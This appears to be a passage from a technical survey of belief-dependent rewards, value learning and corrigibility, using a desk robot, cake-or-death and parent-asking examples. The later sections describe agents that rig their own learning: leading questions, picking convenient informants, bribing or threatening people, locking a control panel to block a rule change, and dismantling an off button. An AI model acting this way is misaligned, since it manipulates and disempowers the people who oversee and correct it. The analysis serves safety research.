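- E[ρ(b′)] ≤ ρ(b) if ρ is concave
- E[ρ(b′)] = ρ(b) if ρ is linear

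So an agent with a convex ρ expects to gain from the observation even if it can't use the result, and an agent with a concave ρ expects to lose. With a linear ρ, the agent's only incentive to observe is the usual value of information.

Entropy H(b) is concave, so a reward of −H(b), which favors certainty, is convex. Measured in nats (using natural logarithms), the desk robot's entropy is about 0.69 at p = 0.5, about 0.33 at p = 0.9 or p = 0.1, and 0 when the robot is certain. If an answer will move p from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, a robot that is rewarded with −H(b) expects to gain about 0.37 from hearing it.

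Araya-López and colleagues prove that if the reward ρ is convex in the belief, the value function is too, for any number of remaining steps. Each step of the Bellman equation adds ρ to an average of convex functions and takes a maximum, and these operations preserve convexity. In *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* (2019), Lauri, Pajarinen and Peters extend the result to teams of agents that can't communicate while they work.

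The theorem matters mainly for computation. Many POMDP programs store a value function as the maximum of a set of linear functions, and a convex ρ can be approximated in the same form by tangents to it. Negative entropy is harder to approximate this way because its slope becomes infinite as the agent approaches certainty, but Araya-López and colleagues show that the error still shrinks to zero as the tangents become denser.

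### Certainty and uncertainty bonuses on the desk

Suppose a designer wants the desk robot to be sure before it acts, and adds a bonus of −λH(b) to the reward for the papers. The robot receives the bonus once, for its belief when it shreds the papers or decides to leave them. The owner still answers truthfully, and asking still reduces the reward by 1.

| Belief | Plan | Ordinary reward | Entropy when the robot acts |
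|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.99 | Shred at once | 9.7 | 0.056 |
| p = 0.99 | Ask, then do as told | 8.9 | 0 |
| p = 0.5 | Leave the papers | 0 | 0.693 |
| p = 0.5 | Ask, then do as told | 4 | 0 |

At p = 0.99 the robot should shred at once, because asking first loses 0.8 in ordinary reward. But asking also removes 0.056 nats of entropy, so once λ exceeds 0.8/0.056, or about 14.3, the robot interrupts its owner to ask even though it is already sure enough to shred.

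Another designer might add +λH(b) to keep the robot unsure, hoping that an unsure robot will keep deferring to people. At p = 0.5 the best plan is to ask, which is worth 4, but the robot then loses 0.693λ of its bonus. Once λ exceeds 4/0.693, or about 5.8, the robot stays unsure by refusing to ask, and it leaves the papers where they are. Above about 7.2 it would rather not hear the answer even if the owner offered it without being asked.

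Rewarding an agent for ignorance can be useful. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, mention medical and household systems that must learn about a person without learning anything confidential. They also describe a museum monitor that earns a reward only when it's more than, say, 90% sure where a visitor is. That reward jumps at the threshold, so it is neither convex nor concave. Their planner simulates many possible futures and estimates the belief in each from samples, so it can handle such rewards without requiring ρ to have a particular shape. They prove that its estimates converge when ρ is continuous, which the museum reward is not.

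### A certainty bonus as a reward for guessing

Satsangi and colleagues show that a convex ρ made of linear pieces is equivalent to an ordinary reward with extra actions. At each step, the agent also guesses the hidden state and receives a reward that depends on whether the guess is right. Their example uses tangents at 0.3 and 0.7 to approximate negative entropy in a two-state problem. In the equivalent guessing game, the reward is −0.35 for a right guess and −1.21 for a wrong one, roughly ln 0.7 and ln 0.3.

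With more tangents, the agent can make finer guesses. In the limit, it announces a probability distribution q and receives a reward of ln q(θ), where θ is the truth. Its expected reward is highest when q equals its belief b, and the maximum is Σ b(θ) ln b(θ) = −H(b). Adding a certainty bonus is therefore equivalent to giving the desk robot a second task, guessing what its owner wants, alongside dealing with the papers. A concave ρ can't be expressed as a reward for guessing in this way, because the maximum of a set of linear functions is always convex.

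The certainty bonus and the guessing game lead to the same plans, because the agent calculates its expected score from its own beliefs. They can give different rewards when those beliefs are wrong. If the owner answers by flipping a coin and the robot treats the answers as reliable, it still receives the full certainty bonus. In the guessing game, it would lose heavily on half its guesses, if someone could check them. A designer can often arrange a check for a physical fact, such as a visitor's position, but the only check on a preference is usually more of the same evidence from the owner.

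### Choosing questions by how much they reveal

Robotics researchers already use information as the objective when they teach robots what people want. The robot shows a person two possible movements, the person picks one, and the robot updates its belief about a set of reward weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a method for choosing the pair with the highest expected information gain, which is the average fall in the entropy of that belief. This equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's true weights. The second term is large when the person finds the two movements hard to tell apart, so the method favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. At the desk, with p = 0.5, a truthful answer provides 0.69 nats and an answer that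 is right 80% of the time provides 0.19.

The robot's starting belief also affects which questions it asks. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot begins with a tight belief about the task features it already understands and a flat belief about the features its instructions left open. Most of the entropy is in the open features, so the robot asks about those.

Information gain can still lead to wasted questions. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many different weights can produce the same behaviour. A robot that is certain its owner wants the papers kept can leave them alone without learning whether losing them would be annoying or disastrous, yet an entropy bonus would reward it for finding out. Ellis and colleagues instead choose questions that distinguish between reward functions only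 if the functions differ in a way that matters, such as how they rank behaviours. Their method did better than ordinary information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task and a language task. This moves the objective partway back towards the value of information, which counts only information that changes the decision.

### Taking the weight from active inference

A designer who adds an information bonus has to decide how much it should count. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, take the weight from active inference, a theory that treats both perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference. An agent of this kind chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy. In Cooper and Velasquez's version, this makes the value of an observation:

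−(cost of observing) + (expected information gain) + (expected value of what follows)

Active inference can be written as a ρ-POMDP in which ρ is the expected information gain. This information term has a weight of 1 if the designer measures information in nats, because the theory derives the reward and information terms from a single formula. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) notes that removing the information term leaves only expected utility. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) shows that the information term approximates the value of information, which brings the agent closer to the policy that maximizes reward.

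If an agent asks questions and then acts, and there is no discounting, its information gains add up to the total fall in entropy. A weight of 1 therefore has the same effect as the desk robot's certainty bonus with λ = 1. The robot would ask at any p between about 0.07 and 0.96, instead of between 0.1 and 0.95, a small and fairly harmless change.

Cooper and Velasquez tested the idea by giving several agents the same search procedure and changing only the weight on the bonus. In Tileworld, an agent looks for a target hidden under one tile of a grid. Each scan has a reward of −1 and indicates, with 80% accuracy, which of two groups of tiles contains the target. The reward is 10 for choosing the right tile and −50 for choosing a wrong one. On a 6×6 grid, the agent with weight 1 and the agent with no bonus both succeeded about 73% of the time. On an 8×8 grid with two-step lookahead, the agent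 with weight 1 found the target 66.5% of the time, and the agent with no bonus found it 2.5% of the time. In an earlier run on the 8×8 grid, the agent with no bonus never scanned. One noisy scan hardly changes a belief spread over 64 tiles, so an agent that looks only two steps ahead sees no benefit in starting. Short-sighted planning fails in the same way on Boutilier's ring of outcomes.

RockSample is a standard test in which a robot moves around a grid, checks rocks from a distance and collects the good ones. With eight rocks on a 7×7 grid, an agent with a bonus weight of 1 earned 19.57 on average, and an agent with no bonus earned 11.75. Setting the weight to 5 by hand raised the average to 20.82. With eleven rocks on an 11×11 grid, the agent with weight 1 and the agent with no bonus both earned 13.64, because neither could search far enough ahead to use what it might learn.

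The bonus is therefore most useful when the agent doesn't plan far enough ahead. It does harm when the agent already does and the stakes are low. In one small task, the agent guesses which of two states is true, gaining 1 if it's right and losing 1 if it's wrong. Each look is 75% reliable and reduces its reward by 0.1. With a bonus of weight 1, the agent looked 5.55 times on average, was right 97.1% of the time and got an average reward of 0.39. Without the bonus, it looked 3.22 times, was right 90.5% of the time and got 0.49. In a simulated inspection of eight components, the bonus also raised accuracy, from 73.0% to 87.9%, but lowered the average reward from −17.85 to −20.60.

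Cooper and Velasquez generated 100 two-state problems at random and checked whether weight 1 came close to the best possible weight. It did in 9% of the problems when the agent looked one step ahead, and in 32% when it looked three steps ahead. Their conclusion that designers no longer need to tune the weight is stronger than these results support.

The derivation also leaves out the units of reward. In standard active inference, the designer expresses preferences as logarithms of probabilities, so they too are in nats. Cooper and Velasquez insert the task's rewards directly, so 10 points count as 10 nats, and the choice of units affects how much weight information gets. If the desk's designer divided every reward by 20, making them +0.5, −1 and −0.05 for asking, the owner's preferences would be the same. But a weight of 1 would act like λ = 20 on the original scale, and the robot would still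 ask its owner at p = 0.99. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves that minimising expected free energy also maximises reward, but only in a limit where reward counts for infinitely more than information.

In all of Cooper and Velasquez's tasks, the hidden facts are physical, such as the position of a tile or the quality of a rock, rather than a person's preferences. The mathematics would also cover a fixed θ, if asking about it doesn't change it. But in the main experiments, the agents know exactly how reliable their sensors are. When agents instead overestimated a diagnostic test's reliability, they stopped testing too early. A robot that learns from a person relies on a likelihood model that is much harder to check than a sensor.

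### Averaging or voting

Units are also a problem within the belief-weighted reward, because averaging reward functions requires a common scale. For example, halving the "keep" reward function lowers the robot's threshold for shredding from 2/3 to 1/2.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) look for a rule that doesn't require ethical theories to share a common scale. Their agent is unsure which theory is right and gives each one a credence, or degree of belief. Each theory has its own reward function, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that some theories have no common unit. They propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence rather than the size of its rewards, which leads them to voting.

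In Ecoffet and Lehman's first system, Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions over the course of a task. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories as competing players, each to score as high as possible by its own standards. They tested the system on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only the harm that the agent causes.

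When there was only one decision to make, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because each theory had no later decision to save votes for and so cast them all. The agent also never compromised, even when a middle option was tolerable under both theories. It still chose the option ranked highest by whichever theory had slightly more credence. In the desk example, the same system would shred the papers whenever p was above 1/2, even if the owner stood to lose a thousand times as much from a mistake as they could gain.

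Their other system, variance voting, removes the chance to vote tactically. The agent takes each theory's scores for the available actions, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which it computes from the variance averaged over the situations it expects to meet. It then adds up the results, weighted by its credence in each theory. This system did respond to the number of people on the track and find compromises. But adding an unwanted option can change the agent's choice. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" action that had the lowest score under both theories. Its utilitarian score was so low that the other utilitarian scores shrank after the rescaling, and in many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley.

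The same effect occurs in the desk example. When the robot can only shred the papers or leave them, variance voting gives each candidate reward function scores of +1 and −1, so the threshold for shredding is again 1/2. If the robot can also burn the desk, which is worth −100 under either function, the standard deviations become about 50 for "discard" and 43 for "keep", and the threshold rises to about 0.70. At p = 0.6, adding the option to burn the desk therefore changes the robot's choice from shredding the papers to leaving them.

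Changing the voting rule can't remove every defect of this kind. Arrow's theorem shows that a deterministic voting system must be a dictatorship if it never picks an option that every voter likes less than another and its choice never depends on irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman also keep credences fixed while the agent acts, so their agents have no reason to ask questions. The argument that free information can't hurt relies on averaging, so showing the same for a voting agent that could learn would require a new argument.

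They also acknowledge that a common scale may exist and merely be hard to find. People could help find it by saying what an agent should do while it is unsure. This seems promising for a single owner. If the owner says "shred them only if you're at least two-thirds sure", the loss from shredding them wrongly must be twice the gain from shredding them rightly. Answers like this provide a scale for the average and, unlike Houlding's method, don't require the owner to compare states of mind directly.

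### Rewards that an experiment can measure

Averaging and voting both start from a given list of candidate reward functions. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy asks which reward functions an agent could learn to satisfy when it can't perceive the reward directly. In the essay's simplest example, an agent chooses between actions that all produce the same observation. Under one hypothesis the first action is always best, and under another the second is. The agent can never find out which hypothesis is true, even though it can't make any irreversible mistakes.

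Two states can have different rewards even when nothing observable differs between them. To avoid this problem, Kosoy attaches rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state is a complete set of predictions, giving the probability of each observation after each action and after anything the agent might do next. Two situations that give the same predictions for every course of action are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward.

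At the desk, the shredded papers look the same whether or not the owner wanted them. The two cases are still different instrumental states as long as the robot can ask the owner, because the owner would answer differently in each. If the owner has died and left no trace of their wishes, no experiment can distinguish the two cases, and the robot must value them equally. People who think the wishes of the dead matter even when nobody can discover them will find this too restrictive.

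Kosoy also requires the reward to be affine, meaning the reward for a mixture of states is the average of their separate rewards. No experiment can distinguish a half-and-half mixture of two instrumental states from a coin flip between them, so a different reward for the mixture would again depend on something unobservable. The affine requirement leads back to the belief-weighted average and excludes a certainty bonus, which gives a lower reward at p = 0.5 than at either extreme.

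The main theorem is that for every continuous affine reward function on instrumental states, there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives an estimate of the reward in the state where the experiment began. The estimate may be noisy, but it is right on average. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end and produces a bounded score defines such a reward function.

An experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to check its progress, but this sets the machinery moving chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent has to look often enough to learn which levers work and then keep the shutter closed most of the time. Cooper and Velasquez's derivation excludes such cases because it assumes that observing the hidden state doesn't change it.

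Kosoy proves a limit on how much an agent loses by having to learn in this way, compared with one that knows its environment from the start. The agent in the proof alternates between ordinary action and experiments that measure the reward. Kosoy assumes that no mistake is permanent, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that can shred the only copy of a document.

It doesn't cover the agent's own destruction either. If an agent receives the same blank observation forever after it stops working, then every way of being destroyed is the same instrumental state, with the same fixed reward. A robot bodyguard could not prefer being destroyed while saving its client to being destroyed for nothing. Kosoy suggests adding a human advisor who knows which irreversible actions are safe. An agent that learned from such an advisor would help to shut itself down if the advisor recommended it, but Kosoy leaves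 the proof to future work.

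## Agents that can steer what they learn, 2011–2020

So far the desk robot has been able to ask its owner a question but not to influence the answer. In practice, a robot can also choose whom to ask, when to ask and how to word the question, and these choices can affect the answer. If the robot scores its work by whatever reward function it ends up believing in, it can sometimes raise its score by steering what it learns toward a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

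### Dewey's value learner

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise a reward signal. Dewey (2011) objected in *Learning What to Value* that such an agent's goal is to collect reward, which isn't what people want from it. Dewey proposed a value learner instead, which starts out not knowing its utility function. The designers give it a rule for what counts as evidence about the function, and it tries to maximise whichever function the evidence supports.

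Let h be a complete history, meaning every action the agent takes and every observation it makes from start to finish. In this report's notation, the value of a policy π to a value learner is:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(θ | h) R_θ(h)

The first sum runs over histories and the second over values of θ. The agent scores each possible future using the reward functions that would become probable if that future occurred.

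*Value learners & wireheading* explains why the agent should use these later probabilities. In its example, a drone has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can find out which for a small penalty. If the drone judges deliveries by its present utility function, which is split evenly between the two places, either delivery scores half a point whatever it has found out, so finding out seems like a waste. It should instead use the utility function it will have after finding out, which gives a full point for delivering to the right place and so makes the small penalty worthwhile.

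The essay also points out that the inner sum in Dewey's formula is just a function of h. A value learner is therefore an ordinary agent with one fixed, rather complicated reward function. Whether it behaves well depends on the rule P(θ | h), which the designers must supply.

### The earlier belief and the later one

If the agent uses Bayes' rule to learn about a fixed θ, it can judge a plan by the belief it holds now or by the one it will hold at the end, and the answer is the same. To use the present belief b, suppose each θ is true in turn, work out which histories would follow, and weight the results by b:

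Σ b(θ) Σ P(h | θ, π) R_θ(h)

b(θ) P(h | θ, π) equals P(h | π) P(θ | h), because each is the probability that θ is true and h happens. P(θ | h) doesn't depend on the policy because the agent chooses its actions without seeing θ. Substituting the second expression for the first gives Dewey's formula. The drone went wrong because it averaged its utility functions first, which ignored the connection between what it would find out and which function was right.

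The two beliefs also agree about finished work. Suppose the desk robot shreds the papers at p = 0.5 and the owner then truthfully says what they wanted. Half the time the robot will conclude that it earned 10, and half the time that it lost 20. The average is −5, which is what the robot expected when it started shredding.

They can disagree when the learning rule isn't Bayesian. Suppose the designers make the robot treat the owner's answer as proof of what the owner wants, and the robot discovers that the owner always says yes to "Shall I clear away this rubbish?" A Bayesian robot would learn nothing from that yes and would stay at p = 0.5, where asking and then shredding is worth −5 − 1, or −6. Under the designers' rule, the robot becomes certain that the owner wants the papers discarded, so the same plan scores 10 − 1, or 9. Dewey's formula uses the later belief, so the robot asks the leading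 question and shreds the papers.

A robot can even steer what it learns about its job after doing the work. *Reward function learning*, a 2018 essay, describes a household robot that doesn't know whether its job is cooking or washing, and can settle this by pushing a lever. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas and then push the lever to "cooking". The trip to the lever earns no reward itself, and only changes the robot's final belief about its job, which determines how much the pizzas count.

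Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, found the same gap in an agent that learns its utility function from a reward signal. The agent takes an action that leads to a state s, sees a reward r, and updates its belief on the assumption that r is the true utility of s. The average utility it assigns to s is then equal to r. It therefore values each action at the reward it expects to see, as a reinforcement learner does, and has the same reason to tamper with its reward sensor.

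Everitt and Hutter's remedy lets the agent take an action only if its forecast of the reward it will see matches the forecast that follows from its belief about utility functions. A chess program that has jammed its sensor at 1 expects to see a 1 on any board, but it doesn't believe that every board is a win, so the rule forbids the jamming. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction the agent's later belief about utility functions equals its earlier one on average, and that the agent values an action by the state it produces instead of the reward signal. They compare honest learning to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is milk, though seeing milk should. An agent that tampers is like someone who looks in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

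### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gave the name "motivated value selection" to the general problem of an agent's current values influencing which values it goes on to learn. An agent that learns by asking questions could pick people likely to give a convenient answer, question them when they are tired, or use leading questions. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten them, or take over the channel and supply the answers itself.

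In Armstrong's main example, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent considers it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one point under the corresponding utility function. It can also ask which is right, and will believe the answer.

In the naive version of the problem, the agent predicts its later actions using its later belief but scores them using its present one. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now scores at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now scores at 1.5. Asking therefore averages 1, while causing three deaths without asking scores 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong notes that this mistake is easy to make without realising it. An agent that scored each outcome by its later belief would get 1 or 3 from asking, an average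 of 2, and would ask.

Correcting that error isn't enough. In the sophisticated version, the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its learning rule leaves its belief evenly split until it hears the answer. Asking is now worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent prefers to stay ignorant and kill three people. If cakes were the easier option, it would make an effort to get someone to say "cake".

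A Bayesian agent couldn't be in this position, because once it knew what the answer would be, it would already believe that cake was right, and three deaths would be worth nothing to it. Armstrong turns this into a requirement called conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now.

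Armstrong then shows that the requirement is still too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy thing and expects to be right half the time, for an average score of 1.5. A reliable source then offers to tell it that the right option is the hard one. With that information it would make one of the right thing and score 1, so it avoids the source. Its probability for cake averages one half whether it listens or not, so it still meets the requirement.

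The remedy is to require conservation given any fact, such as "cake is easy". If an agent meets this stronger condition and knows what the source will say, it already believes that the hard option is right, so it gains nothing by avoiding hearing it from the source. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

It is debatable how much of this is Dewey's fault. A commenter on the essay *Learning values versus indifference* argues that the agent manipulates people only because it treats their words as the truth instead of as evidence about the truth. An agent that equates morality with a button being pressed will press the button, but it has no reason to if its model of the world treats morality as only one of several possible causes of button presses. This seems right, and the leading question at the desk shows the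 same thing. But as the commenter concedes, nobody knows how to write down the model of the world that such an agent would need.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues formally defined these concerns for any learning process, Bayesian or not. A learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function after each complete history. The agent uses Dewey's formula to value policies.

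Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which it should be. The first answer is final. Banking is the easier career, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor one gives 1. Each parent would answer either "banker" or "doctor", so there are four possible worlds, and the learning process behaves differently depending on what the child believes about these worlds.

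- If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it picks its own career by picking a parent. The process is riggable, which means that the average reward function the child expects to end up with depends on its policy.
- If all four worlds are equally likely, either parent gives an even chance of each answer. The choice of parent doesn't change the average, so the process is unriggable. (The full definition requires this at every point in the history, not only at the start.)
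- If the parents are sure to agree, and the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. There is already a fact about which career is right, and asking either parent reveals it.

Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule P(R | μ) that assigns reward functions to environments μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. An earlier essay, *Uninfluenceable agents*, proposed much the same condition, that uncertainty about the reward should come only from uncertainty about the initial state. The desk robot of the earlier sections meets this condition, since θ never changes and the robot learns about it by Bayes' rule.

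An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, because the agent can't expect to shift its own belief about μ in any particular direction. But an unriggable process can be influenceable, as it is when all four worlds are equally likely. In one of these worlds, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks its mother becomes certain of "banker", so for the process to be uninfluenceable, "banker" would have to be the right answer in every world where she says it, including this one. By the same reasoning, "doctor" would have to be the right answer here because the father says it, and no rule P(R | μ) can satisfy both requirements.

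### Giving up reward for certain

Rigging can make an agent choose actions that are worse under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. Asking her lowers the reward for a banker from 10 to 9 and for a doctor from 1 to 0. The child asks her anyway, because it would get 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor.

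Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent sacrifices reward with certainty when, under every reward function it might learn, every possible result of its policy is worse than every possible result of some other policy. They prove that this never happens when the learning process is unriggable. Suppose policy A were best by Dewey's formula, but every possible result of A were worse than every possible result of policy B under every reward function. Then for each reward function, there is a number above all of A's scores and below all of B's. For a mixture of reward functions, the same mixture of these numbers separates the scores. Because the process is unriggable, the agent expects the same average mixture under A as under B, and so the same average dividing number. A's expected score is below that number and B's is above it, so A can't have been best.

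There is a converse. If a process is riggable, one can relabel its reward functions so that the agent does sacrifice reward with certainty. Rigging means that at some point two actions, say *left* and *right*, lead the agent to expect different reward functions. Relabel them like this:

| | Score for *left* | Score for *right* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function the agent learns after *left* | 1 | 2 |
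| Reward function the agent learns after *right* | −1 | 0 |

Both reward functions rate *right* one point higher, but the agent goes left because it gets 1 for going left and 0 for going right. Under the theorem, a riggable process with its original labels might still never do any harm, but designers who allow rigging are relying on the particular reward functions involved.

### Reversing what an agent learns

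An agent that can't rig a learning process may still be able to reverse which reward function it learns in each case. In Armstrong and colleagues' chess example, a coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets 1 point if its own side wins. Before the coin lands, it can take an action that swaps the reward functions but not the sides. The agent has an even chance of getting "white wins" or "black wins" whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent scores by losing, and losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps.

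Armstrong's reliable source used the same loophole. The swap has no effect when averaged over the coin flip, but it has a large effect if the coin lands heads.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions, and so the same best policies, as some uninfluenceable process in a larger set of possible environments. This result is only partly reassuring, because the equivalent process can use reward functions that no parent ever had in mind. For the child who finds all four worlds equally likely, the right reward function becomes one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function when both parents would say "banker", and half of each when the parents would disagree. These mixtures still average out correctly, because a child who hears "banker" from its mother is equally likely to be in either kind of world, and the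 mean of the two functions is the banker function.

A follow-up essay, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, argues that processes in this middle category are also unstable. The child's process is unriggable only because it thinks its mother and father are equally likely to say "banker". Suppose it finds its mother's diary and concludes that she is 80% likely to say it, while its estimate for its father stays at 50%. Asking her is now worth 8.2 and asking him 5.5, and the process has become riggable. In a contrasting example, a ghost will possess whichever parent the child asks and give the ghost's own opinion. If the child finds the ghost's diary, it learns about both answers at once, so it still can't gain by choosing between its parents.

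A learning process can be uninfluenceable, so that the agent has no way to cheat, and still teach the wrong thing. *Reward function learning* gives the examples of finding out what an adult wants and doing the opposite, and of taking instructions from an infant who answers at random.

### The experiment with 36 states

Armstrong and colleagues tested the child's problem on a four-by-three grid. The father is one step west of the agent's start and the mother is two steps east. Money lies just north of the start and a stethoscope just south. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each step subtracts 0.1 under both. The agent learns a parent's answer by stepping onto that parent's square. If it never asks, it scores itself by an equal mixture of the two functions.

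The model has only 36 augmented states, each combining one of 12 locations with one of three beliefs (certain of "banker", certain of "doctor", or evenly split). Armstrong and colleagues trained the agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error, and ran each set-up 1,000 times.

They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose reward function is determined by what the mother would say if the agent walked straight to her. They treated her answer as correct and judged both agents by it.

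| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own final belief | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
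| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know in advance what each parent will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent takes five turns instead of one, because its belief can't change to "banker" until it has visited its mother, even though it already knows her answer.

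In the second case, the standard agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", which would leave it with at most 1 point. So it asks neither, stays evenly split, and takes the money for an expected 4.9 points (half of 10, minus 0.1 for one step). The money is worth nothing under the correct function. For the same reason, Armstrong's cake-or-death agent refuses to ask.

In the third case, the standard agent asks its father because he is closer, which saves two turns. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then fetches something worthless by its mother's standard. This result depends more on the designers' intentions than the other two do. As far as the agent knows, the two parents are equally informative, and it loses points only because Armstrong and colleagues decided that the mother is right. If they had meant the agent to follow whichever parent it asked, its true score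 would have been 5.2.

The experiment also bears on a comment under *Reward function learning*, which proposed using an MDP in which the agent's belief about the reward is a known part of the state, instead of a POMDP in which the reward is hidden. The author replied that a starting belief plus an update rule is just another learning process, and that nothing guarantees it will be uninfluenceable. The 36-state agent supports this reply. Its belief is part of its state, and it plans correctly over those states, yet in the second case it refuses to ask a question whose answer it already knows. The proof that (s, b) contains everything a planner needs relied on b coming from Bayes' rule applied to a fixed θ. When b changes by some other rule, the agent treats its belief as another part of the world it can manipulate to its advantage.

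### Learning what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual repair with an envelope. If the designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function sealed in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence that function. If they choose the function that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If they choose the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour had they never switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence it. It can still put a note in the envelope, but the note contains no information about what would otherwise have been there.

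This works for any learning process. Choose a default policy π₀. For each environment μ, work out what histories π₀ would produce and what the original process would learn from them:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

The result depends only on μ, so the new process is uninfluenceable. In the gridworld, the default policy π₀ was to walk east to the mother. For an agent among real people, the default policy would have to be good at learning without trying to maximise anything. In the comments on *Reward function learning*, its author favours this approach and says the challenge is to define such an agent.

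Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". To rule out rigging, designers must therefore decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". *Reward function learning* similarly notes that human feedback in general depends on what the agent does. It suggests that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other benefits, and that researchers should look for ways to measure and limit it.

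This is a serious difficulty for corrigibility. People who correct an agent change its aims after it has started, which is the kind of process most open to rigging. An uninfluenceable agent won't manipulate the people correcting it, but if its designers chose the wrong learning process, it will respond to their complaints only as far as that process already counts complaints as evidence.

### Making the agent indifferent

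Indifference methods let people change an agent's reward function at run time and try to remove the agent's incentive to cause or prevent the change. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) illustrate several of these methods with the example of a robot that works at a concert. The robot first works at the door, where it gives wristbands to people old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without one.

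Half of the people who arrive are old enough, and judging by appearance is right two times in three. The robot can check someone's ID, but it loses 1 point each time. Staff check one person in a hundred, correct any mistake and deduct 1 point from the robot for it. The robot's expected score is about 0.50 points per person if it hands out wristbands according to appearance and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband.

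A policy counterfactual fixes this by making the reward at the bar depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot can't influence that, so it gives both wristbands and drinks to people it believes are old enough. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the method is no use when people want to control the robot through the actual event. If the staff took away a drunk customer's wristband, the robot would keep serving them, because its reward no longer depends on the actual wristband.

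Another of their methods keeps the actual event and pays the agent compensation. Armstrong had worked out a version of it in 2015. Suppose an agent is maximising u and people switch it to v. After the switch, its score becomes:

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to earn under its new function, and the third adds what it would have earned under the old one. The agent's expected total is therefore the same whether or not the switch happens.

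Without compensation, the desk robot with a fixed rule in favour of shredding scored 8 by locking its control panel to stop its owner installing a rule against shredding. With compensation, allowing the change scores 0 − 0 + 10 = 10, so the robot leaves the panel alone. Once the new rule is in place, the two added terms are constants, so the robot follows the new rule and leaves the papers on the desk. Armstrong proves that, in general, the agent acts purely on u before the switch and purely on v after it. The designers don't need to understand either function in detail.

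The method has side effects. Before the switch, the agent will sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. It also has no reason to maintain the equipment needed for the switch, and an agent indifferent to its off button might take the button apart for materials. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could also delete the compensation without expecting to lose anything, though slightly larger compensation might give it a reason not to.

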